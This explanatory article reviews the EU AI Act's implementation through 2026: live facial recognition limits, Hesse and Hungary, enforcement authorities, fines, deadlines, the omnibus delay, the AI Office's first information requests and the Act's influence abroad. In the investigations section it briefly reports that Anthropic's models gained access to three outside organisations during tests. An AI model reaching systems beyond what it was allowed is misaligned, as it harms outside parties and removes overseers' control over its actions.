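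In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, Patrick Breyer calculated that over 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed crimes, and concluded that governments could use this to justify permanent live surveillance of any public space. The Act's text doesn't support that conclusion. Article 5 allows live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", for a limited time and in a limited area. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, police can't scan visitors at the entrances to a city festival against a watchlist of wanted people unless they have reason to believe that a particular suspect will be there. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but Breyer's reading would leave the word "targeted" with almost no meaning.

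Breyer's other argument, about recordings, is much harder to answer. He warned that police could use facial recognition on stored footage to pursue homeless people for trespassing, graffiti sprayers for damaging property, or demonstrators. The Commission's guidelines confirm much of this. In one example, the police search street and metro footage for a protest organiser who failed to notify the authorities, an offence with a maximum sentence of six months. Article 5 doesn't prohibit the search. In a footnote, the Commission questions whether it would be strictly necessary and cites *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find a peaceful protester. Human rights and data protection law therefore protect the organiser better than the AI Act does.

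The complaint about migrants is also valid. Responding to the March 2024 vote, Amnesty International criticised the Act for failing to protect migrants, refugees and asylum seekers equally. The ban on live biometric identification doesn't apply at border checkpoints, because they don't count as publicly accessible, but it does apply in the street outside. The ban on reading emotions covers only workplaces and schools, whereas Parliament's 2023 position would also have covered border management and policing.

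Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in European policing and border control, adds that the EU's large migration and police databases have a "total exemption" from the Act until 2030. This is slightly overstated, because the databases are exempt from the duties for high-risk systems but the bans in Article 5 already apply to them. In his reported remarks, Benifei does not answer the point about migrants.

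The national security exclusion is probably the clearest reason to reject "no risk at all". The Act doesn't apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission wants authorities to interpret this narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and a police force that uses the same system against ordinary crime must obey the Act. But Article 5 would not stop an intelligence service from scanning every face in a capital's railway stations for national security alone.

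### Live cameras in Frankfurt, and Hungary's Pride law

The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, two days before the Commission published its guidelines. Their effect has since depended heavily on national governments. The German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 its police began using live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station to look for missing people, victims of kidnapping or trafficking, and terrorist threats. Other countries may choose different purposes and crimes, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to vary considerably. Denmark has an opt-out from EU justice policy, so the police rules on live identification don't bind it.

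Hungary has been the most disputed case. In March 2025 its parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned one. The maximum fine was 200,000 forints, about €500. Attending a banned march isn't among the 16 serious crimes, so Article 5 forbids the police to identify marchers live. Comparing photographs of them with a database within minutes, while they were still at the march, would probably count as live under the Commission's test. If officers made the comparison the next day, Article 5 would probably not apply, so a government could still use facial recognition to intimidate demonstrators.

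A new government has since begun to undo Orbán's laws. HVG (2026), a Hungarian news magazine, reported in June that the police had accepted that year's Budapest Pride, but that provisions the police could use to harass marchers were still in force. In September, Human Rights Watch welcomed "an important step" but said more was needed, in *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026). In October, MPs voted to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from an Orbán-era law, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). The power to use facial recognition against petty offences is in separate legislation, so lifting the restrictions on Pride doesn't by itself remove that power.

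## Has the law been enforced as they said, and have other countries followed it?

Tudorache told the press conference that "implementation is going to be key" (Medtech Insight, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act, But Success Hangs On The AI Office*). Benifei likewise said the main task would now be compliance by businesses and institutions. The Act was to become mandatory in stages, and in an interview published two days later, he said he wanted governments to reward companies that complied early (Baccini, 2024, *Benifei*). In September 2024, the Commission launched the AI Pact, a scheme for early compliance. More than 100 companies made voluntary pledges under it, but it offered them no money.

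By early December 2026 the Commission had begun to question AI developers under the Act, but there was no public record of a fine. The rules for high-risk systems, which make up much of the law, were still a year from taking effect.

### Who enforces what

According to the European Commission, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems such as ChatGPT whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. They also remain responsible for AI in policing, border control, the courts and finance, even when the same company made both the system and the model, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

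Suppose a recruitment firm uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Office checks whether OpenAI meets its duties for the model, and a national authority checks the tool. If OpenAI itself sold the tool, the AI Office would usually check both.

Each member state needs at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems that are on sale or in use. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk products. Member states had to name both by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had central contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries with both authorities on 17 June. Another 12 had named one or announced plans, and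 six had named none.

Part of the delay may come from the difficult choice between creating a new agency and using an existing regulator. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that a new agency could recruit specialists but would take a long time to create, while an existing regulator could start sooner but might concentrate on the industries it already knows. They prefer a team of AI experts inside an existing regulator. By June 2026, the bans had applied for 16 months, and in some countries it was still unclear who would enforce them.

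### How large are the fines?

The highest fine, for a banned practice, is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by model providers, the limit is €15 million or 3%. In both cases the percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million for a banned practice, or €300 million for breaking the rules on models. Under the general rules on fines, the limit for small companies is the lower of the two amounts.

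In an interview published by Governance Intelligence, Tudorache said the law had "very sharp teeth". He gave the top fine as 7% or €40 million, which was Parliament's position in 2023, not the final figure. The error makes no difference to the largest companies, for which 7% is far more than the fixed amount in either version. He also said companies must first have a chance to correct their mistakes, and that regulators could take a product off the market if they didn't.

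### The deadlines

| Duty or power | Date expected in March 2024 | Date now in law |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | May 2024 | 1 August 2024 |
| Bans | November 2024 | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the two added later |
| Duties for general-purpose models | May 2025 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | No date in the main press reports | 2 August 2026 |
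| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | May 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | May 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The late entry into force delayed the first three dates by only about three months. In the text that Parliament approved, the high-risk duties would apply after two years for stand-alone systems and after three years for AI in regulated products. Kroet and Andrews both reported three years for all the high-risk duties.

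The gap between the third and fourth rows received little attention in March 2024. For a year, model providers had legal duties, but the Commission couldn't fine them for breaches. The AI Office spent that year supporting companies and holding technical discussions with them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

### The AI omnibus

The EU changed the law to postpone the high-risk duties. The Act leaves most of their technical detail to European standards, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards were late, so companies faced an August 2026 deadline without knowing exactly what would satisfy the requirements.

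The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025 to deal with such problems and reduce what it considered unnecessary burdens. Its version would have started the high-risk duties once standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates, according to a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2026). Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed.

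Parliament approved the result on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen since March, when 569 members voted for Parliament's negotiating position and only 23 abstained. Many of the doubters wanted more deregulation. Pisonero Hernández reports that the conservative ECR group planned to abstain because the changes didn't go far enough, and Tudorache's old group, Renew Europe, had the same complaint. But the Greens and The Left thought that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all.

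The Council adopted the omnibus on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the original deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems.

The best argument for the delay was practical. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), the trade body that had complained about red tape in 2024, warned that "standards will not be ready" and that manufacturers were already struggling with overlapping rules. It wanted lawmakers to pass the delay quickly and take more time over deeper changes. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Arba Kokalari, one of the two MEPs in charge of the omnibus, said companies needed to know whether their products were high-risk. Fixed dates help companies plan, but they don't settle which category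 a product is in.

Consumer groups replied that the delay would punish companies that had prepared on time. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the delay would weaken trust in digital products. Benifei made almost the same argument about trust when he defended the Act in 2024.

Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, raises the more serious objection that the high-risk rules aren't retroactive, so some sensitive systems could escape them permanently. A private company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 doesn't have to comply unless it later changes the design significantly, while a competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply from the first day. The omnibus gave companies another 16 months to start selling stand-alone systems under this exemption.

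How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products constantly, so most old systems might come under the rules within a few years. But Novelli and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a task) shouldn't normally count as a substantial modification. If regulators agree, an old hiring tool could stay outside the rules for a long time.

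The omnibus also delayed regulatory sandboxes, in which start-ups can test products under a regulator's supervision. In March 2024 Benifei had pointed to them as a way to keep start-ups' costs down. National authorities now have until August 2027 to set them up.

It is hard to establish where Benifei and Tudorache stood on the omnibus. Tudorache left Parliament in 2024, and the main reports of the votes mention neither man. The closest evidence of Benifei's view is his essay *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (Benifei, 2025), where he wrote that the challenge was now to apply the Act effectively and give the authorities enough resources. That is compatible with a short delay to finish the standards, so it would be unfair to count him as a supporter or an opponent.

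### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) notes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer more questions, about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, thought the requests showed that the cooperative period was over.

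The AI Office's scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. OpenAI's case concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

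The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open the investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

These are difficult first cases. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing, although people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies might also object to the timing, since both disclosed the incidents before the Commission gained the power to fine them. The Commission could answer that the duties had applied since August 2025.

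Benifei thought the AI Office should have been more active. After the Hugging Face incident, he complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The complaint is partly justified, because the law requires serious incidents to be reported, but that duty may not have applied to models in testing.

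Staffing also limits enforcement. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team for examining the models of 30 companies in depth, though it is enough for a handful of serious cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU has since been expanding the office and adding an enforcement team.

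### The workplace directive

Benifei told the press conference that work on his proposed workplace directive had begun. In his interview with Baccini, he explained that the EU has limited powers over labour law, so a regulation like the AI Act couldn't cover everything. A directive sets goals that each country writes into its own law. He wanted this one to strengthen the role of unions and employers' organisations, and to cover safety and compulsory training.

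No such directive exists yet. In December 2025 Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose one on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. That month the Commission began consulting unions and employers about a broader Quality Jobs Act, which could cover the same subject. A 2024 directive limits the use of software to manage people who work through online platforms, such as food couriers, but it doesn't protect ordinary office or warehouse workers.

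Benifei also said that under the AI Act "all workers will have to know" when their workplace uses an AI system. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus has postponed it to December 2027, along with the other duties for stand-alone systems. The ban on emotion recognition at work, which he mentioned in the same answer, already applies.

### "A signal to the world"

Tudorache told the press conference that the EU had sent "a signal to the world" that it took AI seriously. He wanted the EU to promote its model to other countries and to build a system of governance "with like-minded parties". Thierry Breton, the commissioner, went further and said that Europe was now a global standard-setter in AI.

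Their confidence rested partly on the "Brussels effect", a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. The EU market is so large that foreign companies usually accept its rules to sell there. They may follow those rules worldwide if that costs less than making a separate product for Europe. Governments can also copy EU laws, sometimes because their own companies already comply.

The usual precedent for EU rules having influence outside the EU is its data protection law of 2016. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI Act could have global impact* (2024) pointed out that Meta and Microsoft updated their services within two years of that law. It also warned that AI might be different, because Britain and the United States were putting growth first and China was already influencing standards abroad.

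The effect on companies is more plausible for models than for uses of AI. Training a leading model is expensive, so a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe, and much of the safety testing it does for the EU will be useful elsewhere. An employer that uses AI to assess job applicants can much more easily provide human oversight for European applicants but not for American ones.

Tudorache's second reason, given in the interview published by Governance Intelligence, was that people in many countries had become aware of the risks of AI and were asking for rules. He was probably right, but this makes the EU's influence harder to prove, because a country whose citizens already wanted a law might have passed one anyway. The contents of a foreign law are therefore more useful evidence of that influence than the date it passed.

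**Brazil** has come closest to copying the Act's structure. In December 2024, its Senate passed a general AI bill that bans some uses as excessively risky and places stricter duties on a list of high-risk ones, such as hiring. The bill bans social scoring by public authorities and includes exceptions for police use of live facial recognition. Unlike the EU's law, it requires AI companies to pay for copyrighted works they use in training. The bill still needed approval from the Chamber of Deputies, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

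**South Korea's** AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it covers AI in general, requires labels on AI-generated content and sets stricter duties for sensitive uses, which it calls "high-impact". It also sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. However, it has no equivalent of the EU's list of banned practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. The government promised at least a year without fines. Korean lawmakers were discussing AI bills before the EU had finished its Act, so the EU's draft probably influenced the law's categories but wasn't the reason for having a law.

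**The United States** moved in the opposite direction at federal level, and President Trump's government can hardly be described as a partner in promoting the EU's model. Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

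Some states have been more receptive. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 with duties for both developers and users of high-risk systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law resembles the EU's approach but concentrates on discrimination. Colorado later postponed its start from February to June 2026. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas dropped its planned duties for high-risk systems, keeping only a few narrower rules such as a ban on social scoring by government.

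California's September 2025 law on frontier models, the most advanced ones, has more in common with the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But the law has no general system of risk levels, and its threshold of 10^26 operations comes from the 2023 US executive order, not from the EU. The two sets of rules may be similar because lawmakers in both places listened to the same researchers and companies.

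**Japan** is the sort of like-minded democracy that Tudorache hoped to work with, but the AI law it passed in May 2025 took little from the EU's Act. It promotes AI research and use, and companies are expected to cooperate with the government. The law has no list of banned uses, no category of high-risk systems and no fines.
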